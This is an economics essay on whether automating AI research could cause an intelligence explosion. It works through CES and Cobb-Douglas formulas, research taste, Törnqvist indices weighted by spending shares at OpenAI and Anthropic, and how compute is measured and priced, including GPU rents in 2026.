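The defender replies that this could be true and offers some evidence. Researchers at the slow company would have no use for more chips, because they couldn't write the code to use the ones they had. Researchers at real laboratories constantly ask for more, so the defender infers that experiments already limit them. But the defender concedes that more compute would probably help the slow company too, for example through automated searches over model designs. Biological evolution similarly produced brains by trying many variants with essentially no research labor. Wanting more chips is therefore weak evidence that better researchers would add little.

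The time experiments take may also limit research, regardless of the quantity of compute. Some experiments have to run one after another because researchers need to see one result before planning the next. If each takes a week, a line of research can include only 52 of them in a year, however many people and chips the laboratory has. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half waiting for results. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the same work takes 55% as long, so her output rises by about 80%. She could then spend less time waiting, but only if she can answer some of her questions with shorter runs.

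The defender sketches a formula in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort once effort is large enough. Written so that no effort means no progress, it is

progress = log(1 + √(L × E) / 1,000)

where E is the number of experiments. If √(L × E) is 1,000 today, a hundredfold increase in labor raises progress 3.5-fold, and a tenfold increase in progress takes about a million times the labor. The defender doesn't find this very convincing. Applied to other sciences, it would imply that scaling up research soon becomes almost pointless, and the constant has to be just right for labor to matter a lot up to today's level and very little beyond it. Still, waiting for results must slow research to some extent, and the abacus example doesn't show otherwise.

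Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats limits on doing research in parallel as a separate obstacle to an intelligence explosion, which they delay if weak and prevent if strong. Laboratories can invest in making research easier to do in parallel, so these limits may change. An automated laboratory can also improve its AI researchers' judgment about what to try, instead of only running more of them.

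### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced AI 2027, separates this judgment from other research labor and calls it research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), combines coding labor with experiment compute and multiplies the result by taste.

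The model first combines the coding tasks done by people with those done by AI systems, using a CES formula with a ρ of −2. At that value, doing more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another, so people remain a bottleneck until AI can do nearly all of them. The model then raises total coding labor, L_c, to a power of about 0.5 as a penalty for working in parallel, so a hundred times as many coders get about as much done as the original number working ten times as fast.

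Next, the model combines coding labor with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, X:

X = [α × (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L_c^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The median estimate of ρ here is −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87. With equal starting weights, a hundredfold increase in coding labor raises throughput 2.9-fold. Most of the loss comes from the parallel penalty, since Cobb-Douglas with the same penalty would give only a 3.2-fold increase. If coding labor became unlimited, throughput would approach a ceiling of about 88 times its starting level.

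Taste, T, enters after this step:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × T × X

The exponent 1 − β replaces φ in the law of motion. As algorithms improve and training compute grows, AI systems get better at coding and develop better research taste, and both improvements feed back into the equation.

Main parameters of the research part of the AI Futures Model:

| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ρ between coding tasks | −2 | Tasks barely replace each other |
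| Exponent on coding labor | about 0.5 | 100 times the labor counts as 10 times |
| Exponent on experiment compute | 0.65 | 100 times the compute counts as 20 times |
| ρ between coding and experiments | −0.155 | Weak complements |
| Taste of a 99.9th-percentile researcher | 3.7 | Relative to the median researcher |
| Speed of research with unlimited coding labor | 2 to 201 (90% interval) | Relative to the present speed |

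The throughput parameters come largely from judgments about hypothetical cases, such as how much slower research would be with a tenth of the experiment compute, or how fast it would go with unlimited coding labor. For taste, the modelers had a survey with 12 responses. They based their estimate of how quickly AI taste improves on how fast AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. They acknowledge that only some parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

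The wide interval in the last row shows that the ceiling can't be estimated well from ρ without the weights. With ρ fixed at −0.155, the ceiling is 2 if compute starts with 90% of the weight and 201 if it starts with 44%.

### Why taste escapes the ceiling

Suppose experiment compute limits the gain from coding labor to tenfold, and a laboratory has reached that limit. If its average taste then rises from the level of a median researcher to the 99.9th percentile, research becomes 37 times as fast as it was before the coding gains. If taste improves by the same proportion again, the speed-up reaches 137 times. If the model multiplied coding labor by taste instead, both figures would be 10.

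The throughput formula has constant returns to its two adjusted inputs, coding labor and experiment compute, so multiplying throughput by T has the same effect as multiplying both inputs by T. Choosing better experiments yields more progress from each one, so it acts like having more experiment compute as well as more labor.

Improving taste makes an explosion possible even though coding and compute are complements. Suppose hardware is fixed and coding no longer helps, so X is constant. If taste rises as A^m, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β). Progress speeds up if m is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The modelers call this a taste-only singularity, and it occurs in 38% of their simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved, but growth in compute and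 further automation of coding also help.

The key question is how far taste can improve. Once every experiment succeeds, better taste helps only if the successes get bigger. They might, since an excellent researcher may find a new training method where an average one finds a better setting for the old method. The model measures AI taste in standard deviations above the median researcher and assumes that each one multiplies taste by about 1.5, up to an eventual limit. But nobody has observed a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, so nobody knows whether such a researcher's ideas would be worth roughly 45 times as much as the median researcher's.

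Taste may also depend on experiments. A critic of the model argues that researchers develop judgment by seeing what works, and that this judgment loses value as research moves into unfamiliar areas. A laboratory short of experiments would then also be slow to improve its taste, so taste would not be a separate way around the compute limit. AI systems have an advantage here, because every copy could learn from all of the laboratory's experiments, while a person sees only a few.

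The model could also be too pessimistic. One of the modelers notes that a laboratory with vast amounts of labor could shift toward research that needs less compute, as Jones's hypothesis suggests, but the model leaves this out. Another modeler wants to study limits on serial speed more closely, since the model assumes experiment compute will be the bottleneck.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines all labor with compute in a Cobb-Douglas formula. It has no separate term for taste, so it requires far fewer guesses. In this formula, fixed compute never puts a ceiling on research input, and the main limit is the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does 99% of the work almost instantly, labor becomes at most 100 times as productive. With compute fixed and equal weights on labor and compute, research input then rises at most tenfold. METR assumes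 that automation never reaches 100%, so the gain from AI labor is limited at any given level of automation. But the model doesn't separate the effect of writing code a hundred times as fast from the effect of choosing far better experiments.

### Progress with constant compute

In March 2026, another modeler proposed looking beyond CES altogether. CES describes how labor and compute combine at a given moment, whereas an explosion depends on whether new ideas keep making the same labor and compute more productive. His or her equation for research on a fixed stock of chips amounts to

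dA/dt = c × A^φ × (A^a × K)^κ × (A^δ × L)^λ

The exponent a describes how much better algorithms increase the effective supply of experiment compute, and δ describes how much they improve AI researchers. The exponents κ and λ measure how much research gains from each input. With chips and the number of AI researchers constant, progress accelerates if

φ + a × κ + δ × λ > 1

The modeler considers δ the most important unknown. Nobody can measure it yet, and other fields offer no precedent, because discoveries in most fields don't make the researchers more effective.

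The distinction between a single moment and a feedback loop is useful because a sixfold ceiling on today's speed-up doesn't determine what happens after algorithms have improved a thousandfold. But the equation multiplies compute by labor, as a Cobb-Douglas function does, so it rules out by assumption the ceiling that the skeptics worry about.

The modeler acknowledges that one could put a CES formula inside the equation, and doing so changes the condition. If the inputs are complements, R eventually grows only as fast as the slower of the two effective inputs. With λ as the exponent on the combined input R, progress keeps accelerating only if

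φ + λ × min(a, δ) > 1

For example, with φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, both a and δ must exceed 0.375. Even an enormous improvement in AI researchers isn't enough if better algorithms don't increase the amount of experimentation that a fixed stock of chips can support. If they do, progress can keep accelerating even at ρ = −0.4.

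## Weighting growth by spending

The dispute over σ is about what would happen if labor grew much faster than compute. Measuring how fast research input has grown so far is easier. Cunningham and colleagues show that it can be done without σ, using a laboratory's spending on labor and compute to weight the growth of each.

### From costs to weights

Suppose a laboratory spends 41% of its research budget on labor and 59% on experiment compute, and has chosen the cheapest mix of the two for the amount of research it does. Hiring 1% more labor costs 0.41% of the budget. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar buys the same amount of research whichever input it is spent on, because otherwise the laboratory could save money by moving dollars from one input to the other. So 1% more labor adds as much research as 0.41% more of both inputs, which costs the same. Under constant returns to scale, that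 raises R by 0.41%. Labor's output elasticity is therefore 0.41, the same as its cost share.

The algebra is short. Let p_L and p_K be the prices of a unit of labor and a unit of compute, and let μ be the cost of one more unit of R. At the cheapest mix,

p_L = μ × ∂R/∂L and p_K = μ × ∂R/∂K

Multiplying each price by the quantity of its input gives spending on that input, so labor's share of total spending is

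S_L = L × ∂R/∂L / (L × ∂R/∂L + K × ∂R/∂K)

μ has canceled. Under constant returns, the expression in brackets equals R, a result known as Euler's theorem. What remains is (L/R) × ∂R/∂L, which is the definition of labor's output elasticity. The same steps give compute's elasticity, and since R grows at the elasticity-weighted average of the growth rates of its inputs,

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_K × g_K

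The derivation works for Cobb-Douglas, for CES with any ρ, and for smooth formulas that haven't been specified. It assumes that the laboratory minimizes costs. Cunningham and colleagues note that if it doesn't, its spending still reflects its beliefs about what each input contributes, though those beliefs may be wrong.

### Growth from deflated spending

The same number can come from the growth of the whole research budget. Spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so the growth rate of total spending splits into two share-weighted averages, one for prices and one for quantities. The average for quantities is g_R. Rearranging gives

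g_R = growth of total spending − share-weighted growth of input prices

Statisticians use this method, called deflating, to convert a country's output in dollars into real output. It is useful here because laboratories may be more willing to publish a total budget than a count of researchers and chips. But it still requires the spending shares, which determine how much the price of compute matters relative to wages.

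Converting spending growth into growth in R also requires the right prices. According to Cunningham and colleagues, no existing price index fits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. Suppose a laboratory with the shares above triples its budget in a year, an increase of 1.10 log points, while wages rise 10% and compute gets 30% cheaper. Input prices fall by about 0.17 log points on average, so R grows by 1.27 log points. Assuming ordinary inflation of 3% would give 1.07 instead.

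### Divisia and Törnqvist indices

Economists call an index with these weights a Divisia index. Its growth rate at each moment is the share-weighted average of the growth rates of the inputs, and the shares change continuously as spending changes. Nobody has continuous data on a laboratory's accounts, so in practice one uses the Törnqvist index, which averages the shares at the start and end of each period:

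ln(R1/R0) = ½ × (S_L0 + S_L1) × ln(L1/L0) + ½ × (S_K0 + S_K1) × ln(K1/K0)

This looks like a rough approximation, but it is exactly right for one important formula. The translog, short for transcendental logarithmic, lets the logarithm of R be a quadratic function of the logarithms of the inputs. With constant returns and two inputs, it is

ln(R/K) = a + s × z + ½ × b × z²

where z is the logarithm of L/K. Labor's output elasticity is the slope of this curve, s + b × z, so it changes in a straight line as z changes. When z goes from z0 to z1, ln(R/K) changes by

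(z1 − z0) × [s + ½ × b × (z0 + z1)]

The square bracket is the average of labor's elasticities at the start and the end. If the laboratory minimizes costs, these elasticities equal labor's shares of its costs, and the Törnqvist formula gives the change in ln R without requiring s or b.

This result comes from Diewert (1976), *Exact and superlative index numbers*. Hartwick (2020) revisits it for consumers, with utility in place of research input, and discusses how it depends on homogeneity, the property that constant returns provide here. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, extend it to translog production with any returns to scale and allow production methods to change between the two dates. In that case, no single formula for R covers both dates. The two bundles of inputs can be compared using either the earlier or the later methods, and the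 Törnqvist index gives the mean of the two results. This extension is useful for AI research because its methods rarely stay the same for a year.

The translog can match the level, slope and curvature of any smooth formula at a given point, so a modeler can use it without believing that it is the true formula. Economists call such formulas flexible. With b = 0, the translog becomes Cobb-Douglas. If labor and compute are complements, b is negative, and labor's weight falls as labor becomes abundant. Indices that are exact for a flexible formula are called superlative. According to an IMF manual on index numbers, the three best-known superlative indices, Fisher, Walsh and Törnqvist, approximate each other so closely that the choice between them usually matters little.

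### Why the shares should move

Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), a cost-minimizing laboratory spends the same fraction of its budget on labor regardless of prices, so fixed weights are correct. With any other σ, the fraction changes as relative prices change, and fixed weights gradually become wrong. Suppose a laboratory initially spends equal amounts on labor and chips, and labor then becomes so cheap that the laboratory uses ten times as much of it with the same chips.

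Increase in research input when labor rises tenfold and experiment compute stays fixed, by arithmetic from the CES formula:

| ρ | Labor's share afterward | True increase in R | Estimate from starting shares | Törnqvist estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.28 | 2.45 | 3.16 | 2.47 |
| −0.2 | 0.39 | 2.77 | 3.16 | 2.78 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.50 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.61 | 0.80 | 4.60 | 3.16 | 4.48 |

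The estimate from starting shares is the same in every row and is wrong by up to 31%. The Törnqvist estimate is within 3% of the true value in every row, even though calculating it doesn't require knowing ρ. The later share already reflects ρ because the laboratory has adjusted its spending to the true ρ.

The estimate is less accurate for bigger changes. If labor rises a hundredfold in one step and ρ is −0.4, the Törnqvist estimate is a 4.3-fold increase, while the true increase is 3.9-fold. With another set of accounts from when labor has risen tenfold, one can calculate the increase in two steps and multiply the results, which gives 4.0. More frequent accounts therefore make the index more accurate, especially when the inputs change quickly.

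### OpenAI's budget in 2024

The shares of 0.41 and 0.59 come from the OpenAI budget that Ho and Whitfill use, with $700 million for salaries and $1,000 million for research compute. With their growth rates for staff and compute, R grew by

0.41 × 0.85 + 0.59 × 1.3 ≈ 1.11 log points a year

or about a tripling. (The 1.3 is the growth of spending on compute. If each dollar also bought more computing power every year, the quantity grew faster.)

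The $1,000 million is probably much too low. In October 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had amortized this cost, spreading it over "multiple years" in its accounts. The index should measure the experiments that OpenAI ran in 2024, so it should count the full cost in that year. Assuming that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, Epoch AI estimates $2 billion of research compute. OpenAI also reported $3 billion of training compute. Since nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI combines the two into $5 billion of research and development compute.

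Some of the $5 billion went to final training runs rather than experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put these runs at about $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of research compute spending, so this correction is usually modest. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. This affects counts of calculations but not cost shares, since an idle rented chip costs as much as a busy one.

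Labor's cost share at OpenAI in 2024 and growth of research input, with salaries of $700 million and Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, by arithmetic:

| What counts as research compute | Spending ($ billion) | Labor's share | Growth of R (log points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute as reported | 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| Without amortization | 2.0 | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| All research and development compute except final training runs | 4.5 | 0.13 | 1.24 |
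| All research and development compute | 5.0 | 0.12 | 1.24 |

Labor's share falls by more than two-thirds, while the growth of R rises by only about 11%. But the share matters a great deal for automation. In the first row, 10% more labor raises R by 4%, compared with 1.3% when there is $4.5 billion of compute.

These shares are all imprecise. Epoch AI cautions that the compute figures come from documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so they rely on projections for the last three months of the year. The figures are consistent with OpenAI's revenue and large losses. The salary figure leaves out equity, a big part of pay at AI companies. If equity doubled the cost of labor, labor's share would rise from 0.13 to 0.24, assuming $4.5 billion of compute. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training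 models.

The budget is also out of date. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. The comparable total for 2024 was about $7 billion. Labor's share is now even lower, unless spending on staff has also risen about sevenfold or serving customers takes most of the increase.

### One Törnqvist step

To see how changing shares enter the calculation, start from the reported $700 million and $1,000 million, and suppose the following year goes like this. OpenAI's staff doubles and pay per person rises 10%, so salaries cost $1,540 million. Its experiment compute quadruples and the price of a unit falls 10%, so compute costs $3,600 million. Labor's share has fallen from 0.41 to 0.30, with an average of 0.356. The Törnqvist step is

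0.356 × ln 2 + 0.644 × ln 4 ≈ 1.14 log points

and R has grown 3.1-fold. The starting shares alone would give 1.10, and the final shares 1.18.

Deflating total spending by input prices gives the same answer. Spending rose from $1,700 million to $5,140 million, or 1.106 log points. With the average shares as weights, wages contributed 0.034 to input price growth and compute contributed −0.068, so input prices changed by −0.034. Subtracting that change from spending growth gives 1.14 again. The two methods can differ slightly when growth is measured over discrete periods, but here they differ by less than 0.001.

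The error from using 2024 shares is only 0.04 in the first year. But if the labor share kept falling, a modeler who never updated the weights would understate the contribution of compute by more each year.

### Adding inference compute

Until recently, two inputs were enough. Now that laboratories also buy research labor in the form of computing power, Cunningham and colleagues add inference compute as a third input with its own share:

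g_R = S_L × g_L + S_K × g_K + S_inf × g_inf

Here S_L covers only people. This avoids assuming that AI workers and human researchers are interchangeable, as adding them together in researcher-equivalents would require. The shares reflect how useful each input is at the current mix.

The third input, coding inference, has grown very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for a family of models, reports that coding inference's share of research compute rose 100-fold over six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, because it can't exceed 100%. Internal token use by AI agents, which probably includes teams outside research, grew about 22-fold. OpenAI notes that neither figure measures research progress on its own.

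Suppose inference rises from 0.1% to 10% of a laboratory's research compute over six months. Compute accounts for 80% of research spending throughout, and staff account for 20%. To isolate the effect of inference, suppose also that the total budget, the number of staff and all prices stay the same, so the added inference compute comes from experiments. Inference then rises from 0.08% to 8% of research spending.

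Contribution of inference compute to the growth of R over six months in this hypothetical case, by arithmetic:

| Shares used | Contribution (log points) |
|---|---|
| Starting share | 0.004 |
| Final share | 0.37 |
| Average of the starting and final shares | 0.19 |
| Six monthly Törnqvist steps | 0.083 |
| Continuously updated shares | 0.079 |

A hundredfold increase in AI labor hardly counts if it is weighted by the starting share alone. Using only the final share would weight the first coding agents as if the laboratory had already been spending 8% of its budget on them. Averaging the two shares avoids both extremes, but over six months it still gives more than twice the right contribution, because a hundredfold change is too large for a single step. Monthly accounts reduce the error to about 5%.

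Deflating spending confirms the last row. Neither the budget nor any price has changed, so R can't have grown, and the 0.079 from inference exactly offsets the loss from experiments. The laboratory presumably moved a tenth of its research chips to coding agents because the agents had improved. Counting chips misses that improvement, while counting the agents' work would capture it. If each chip's agents steadily became ten times as productive over the six months, R would rise by about 4%. The size of the gain depends on the unit used to measure AI labor, which is a separate question from how to weight that labor.

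The inference share today is unknown, but it is unlikely to be negligible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI probably pays less than its list prices for this inference, but the inference its heaviest users consume may well still cost more than their salaries.

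### The calibration and its missing data

Cunningham and colleagues use the index for a rough estimate of the returns to research. They assume that research staff and experiment compute both roughly triple each year (growth of about ln 3, or 1.1 log points). Because the rates are equal, R also triples each year, whatever the shares are. They also use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so the return to research is 1.

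The economists don't have the spending shares, and they don't need them if staff and compute grow at the same rate. But the rate they use for staff is at the top of their cited range, two- to threefold annual growth in headcount at leading laboratories. If staff only doubled each year, R would grow by 0.93 log points a year with a labor share of 0.41, and the return would be 1.18. The rate for compute comes from the growth of AI chips as a whole, not from any laboratory's experiments. The economists also leave out inference because its share was probably still low and their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. That was sensible for 2024, but at a growth rate of 100-fold in six months, each percentage point of spending on inference would add about 0.09 log points to the annual growth of R, so a share of 5% would add more than 0.4.

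The return determines how useful AI must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. With a return of 1, progress accelerates if each additional point on the index raises research input by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think that may be too high.

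Cost shares give another way to estimate this gain. If the quality of AI workers can substitute for their quantity at a constant rate γ, one more point raises R by about γ × S_inf. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier research. For the gain to reach 15%, inference would need to be half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the research behind γ dates from 2023, before coding agents were widely used.

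In a note published by METR, two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Better estimates would require laboratories to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and inference, and how each has changed. Employee counts don't separate researchers from other staff, and the known split of research compute doesn't show compute's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues also found no record of any laboratory's total research spending over time.

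Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which appeared a few weeks after the paper, fills part of the last gap. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. According to the article, total research and development spending also grew about fivefold, or 1.6 log points. If input prices didn't change, Anthropic's research input grew about fivefold too, much faster than the tripling in the calibration. If compute got cheaper, research input grew even faster.

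With input growth of 1.6 and algorithmic progress still at 1.1, the return to research would be about 0.7, and each point of capability would have to raise research input by 22% instead of 15%. But the input growth comes from one company in an exceptional year. The spending includes final training runs, and algorithms may have improved faster than in 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company's total compute spending, including the cost of serving customers, tripled in 2025, which is closer to the calibration.

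### Why shares can't predict a hundredfold rise

Cost shares describe the effect of a small change from the current mix of inputs. The effect of a large change also depends on ρ, which could differ widely between two laboratories with identical spending. If labor and compute start with equal cost shares, a hundredfold rise in labor on the same chips would raise R 3.9-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 35-fold at ρ = 0.61.

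A Törnqvist step can't predict this difference because it requires labor's share after the increase, which nobody can observe beforehand. That share would be 0.14 at ρ = −0.4 and 0.94 at ρ = 0.61, so guessing it amounts to guessing σ.

Applying today's labor share to a hundredfold rise in labor assumes Cobb-Douglas, which gives up the main advantage of weighting growth by spending. Under that assumption, the rise would increase R by a factor of 100^0.41, or 6.7, with OpenAI's reported budget, but by a factor of only 1.9 with $4.5 billion of experiment compute.

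## Units and prices for compute and labor

A research input index needs a growth rate and a cost share for each input, and both depend on measurement choices. The same compute purchases can amount to 2.5-fold or 4.5-fold growth in a year, depending on the unit. Labor's cost share can be small or large, depending on how one values the stock that companies give their staff.

### One year's purchases in three units

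A modeler can measure compute in chip-hours, FLOPs, or dollars. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and newer chips perform more of them per hour. Measuring compute in dollars requires only the laboratory's accounts.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, a 3.1-fold increase in dollars. Both figures include compute for serving customers.

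Converting growth in dollars to growth in FLOP requires the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI estimates performance per dollar each quarter by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them. It grew by 45% a year between 2023 and 2025, or 49% after adjusting for inflation. If OpenAI's costs follow that trend, 3.1-fold growth in its spending gives about 4.5-fold growth in its FLOP (3.1 × 1.45).

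Converting dollars to chips requires the price of a typical chip. Nvidia's GB300, which appeared in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as fast. Over those nine years, price rose 21% a year and speed rose 80% a year. With 3% inflation, a chip costs about 25% more each year, so the 3.1-fold annual growth in OpenAI's spending becomes 3.1/1.25, or 2.5-fold, growth in chip-hours.

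Growth of OpenAI's compute from 2025 to 2026 in three units, by arithmetic from these trends, with a compute share of 0.59:

| Unit | Growth | Log points | Contribution to growth of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Dollars | 3.1-fold | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| FLOP | 4.5-fold | 1.51 | 0.89 |

The trend is only a rough guide to any single year. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

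The unit also affects estimates of past returns to research. Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.3 log points a year is for compute measured in dollars. Chips sold in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2023, so FLOP probably grew by about 1.5 log points a year. Measuring compute in FLOP raises the growth of R from 1.15 to about 1.29 and lowers the estimated return from 0.96 to about 0.86.

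FLOP are usually the best of the three units, because a training experiment needs a certain number of calculations rather than a certain number of chips. But the count depends on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts 32-bit operations, which makes old and new chips comparable but leaves out the faster, less precise formats that newer chips support. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits each one uses, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats.

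Peak speed can also be the wrong measure of quality. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold. Reading and writing memory often limits how fast a chip can run a model, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips grows 4.1-fold a year. An experiment that spends most of its time generating text may therefore have gained more from new chips than the FLOP figures suggest.

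### Scale and quality in the formulas

Measuring compute in racks of a hundred chips instead of single chips changes only the scale. This doesn't affect growth rates under Cobb-Douglas, but in a CES formula it changes γ unless the formula is normalized to a base year.

Measuring compute in FLOP instead of chips changes the growth of R because FLOP per chip keeps rising. If FLOP per chip grows at a log rate g_q, the switch adds γ × g_q to the growth of R under Cobb-Douglas. With a γ of 0.59 and FLOP per chip growing 45% a year, that is 0.22 log points a year.

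In a CES formula, a quality adjustment also changes the later weights, and therefore which input appears scarce. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff and compute budget for ten years while FLOP per dollar rises by 45% a year, or 41-fold overall. Labor and compute start with equal weights. If the modeler measures compute in dollars, R and the weights stay the same. If the modeler measures it in FLOP, R rises 6.4-fold under Cobb-Douglas but only 3.4-fold at ρ = −0.4, where compute's weight falls to 0.18.

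The choice of price series affects estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, because these estimates compare changes in compute per researcher with changes in relative prices. If compute per researcher rises eightfold while the wage relative to the price of compute doubles, σ is 3. If another price series shows the relative wage rising eightfold, the same purchases imply a σ of 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, their estimate of σ for raw compute falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the lower estimate implies that compute and labor are mild complements rather than substitutes.

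### Renting and owning chips

Whitfill and Wu use cloud rental rates to measure the price of compute. They match each company to its cloud provider, such as OpenAI to Microsoft Azure, and to the chips it was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and H100 in 2024. They divide the FLOP a chip can perform in an hour by the hourly rent. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second and rents for $3 an hour delivers 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. They acknowledge that their estimates of each company's mix of chips involve guesswork.

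For a company that owns its chips, the comparable price is what owning them costs for a year:

annual cost = purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) + running costs

Chips bought this year will still be useful next year, so their purchase price alone is not a yearly cost. In a competitive market, the annual cost of owning chips should match a year's rent. If rents were higher than that cost, more companies would buy chips to rent out, and if they were lower, cloud providers would stop buying.

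OpenAI's spending can be roughly checked against the cost of owning a data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With 10% interest and a six-year life, ownership costs about $11 billion a year, made up of $6.3 billion in depreciation, $3.8 billion in interest and $0.9 billion in operating costs. With a three-year life, it costs about $17 billion a year. OpenAI's rented capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, so it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts, and its spending of $16 billion comes to $12.8 billion per gigawatt. This is within the range for ownership, but that range is wide because the useful life of chips is uncertain. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a dispute between companies that favor long lives and others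 that consider about three years most accurate.

Nvidia's profit margin raises what a cloud provider pays for chips, and the provider passes this cost on in the rent, so Nvidia's market power does not by itself make the rental and ownership prices of compute diverge. Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips isn't competitive, but cite an Epoch AI finding that the two prices give fairly similar costs. A high margin increases compute's share of costs, and this larger share is correct because the laboratory pays the high price when it chooses between chips and researchers.

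The chip designer's margin makes compute harder to value for companies that design their own chips. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. But Epoch AI values the TPU at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the GB300 at the price Nvidia charges customers. Google could rent its TPUs to other companies, so it gives up that rent when it uses them for research. Valuing them at manufacturing cost therefore makes compute's share too low and labor's too high.

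### Scarcity and the rents of 2026

The rent for a given chip rose in 2026, although modelers usually assume that compute gets cheaper every year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a public index of one-year rental contracts for H100s, and IntuitionLabs quotes SemiAnalysis's contract prices. The data providers Silicon Data and Ornn track rents for several chips. Asianet Newsable reports Ornn's figures in *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and covers list prices at the cloud company Nebius in *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

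Changes in rental prices for Nvidia chips:

| Price series | Chip | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour | IntuitionLabs |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August 2026 | just under $2 to nearly $3 | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| Silicon Data | B200 | January to August 2026 | just under $5 to about $5.50–5.80 | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
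| Ornn | H100 | January to late October 2026 | up 35% | Asianet Newsable |
| Ornn | B200 | January to late October 2026 | up 120% | Asianet Newsable |
| Ornn | H200 | January to late October 2026 | up 160% | Asianet Newsable |
| Nebius, list prices | H100 | October 1, 2026 | $3.85 to $4.50 | Asianet Newsable |

GPU rents have clearly risen, but sources disagree on how much. Another iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also uses Ornn's data but gives increases since January of 9% for the older A100, 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. Asianet Newsable also reports 9% and 143%, but as the range by which rents exceed what they would be if chips lost value evenly over six years, so the iXBT article may have confused the two comparisons. The iXBT article also says that H100 and B200 rents fell by about 23% early in the year before recovering, while SemiAnalysis's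 contract prices were rising.

Advertised rates and transaction prices also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Mixing advertised rates for one year with transaction prices for another would produce a false price change of up to 29%.

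Averages across chips can also mislead. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but part of the increase reflects the addition of faster chips to the group. A price index for compute should compare the same chip over time or divide each rent by the chip's performance.

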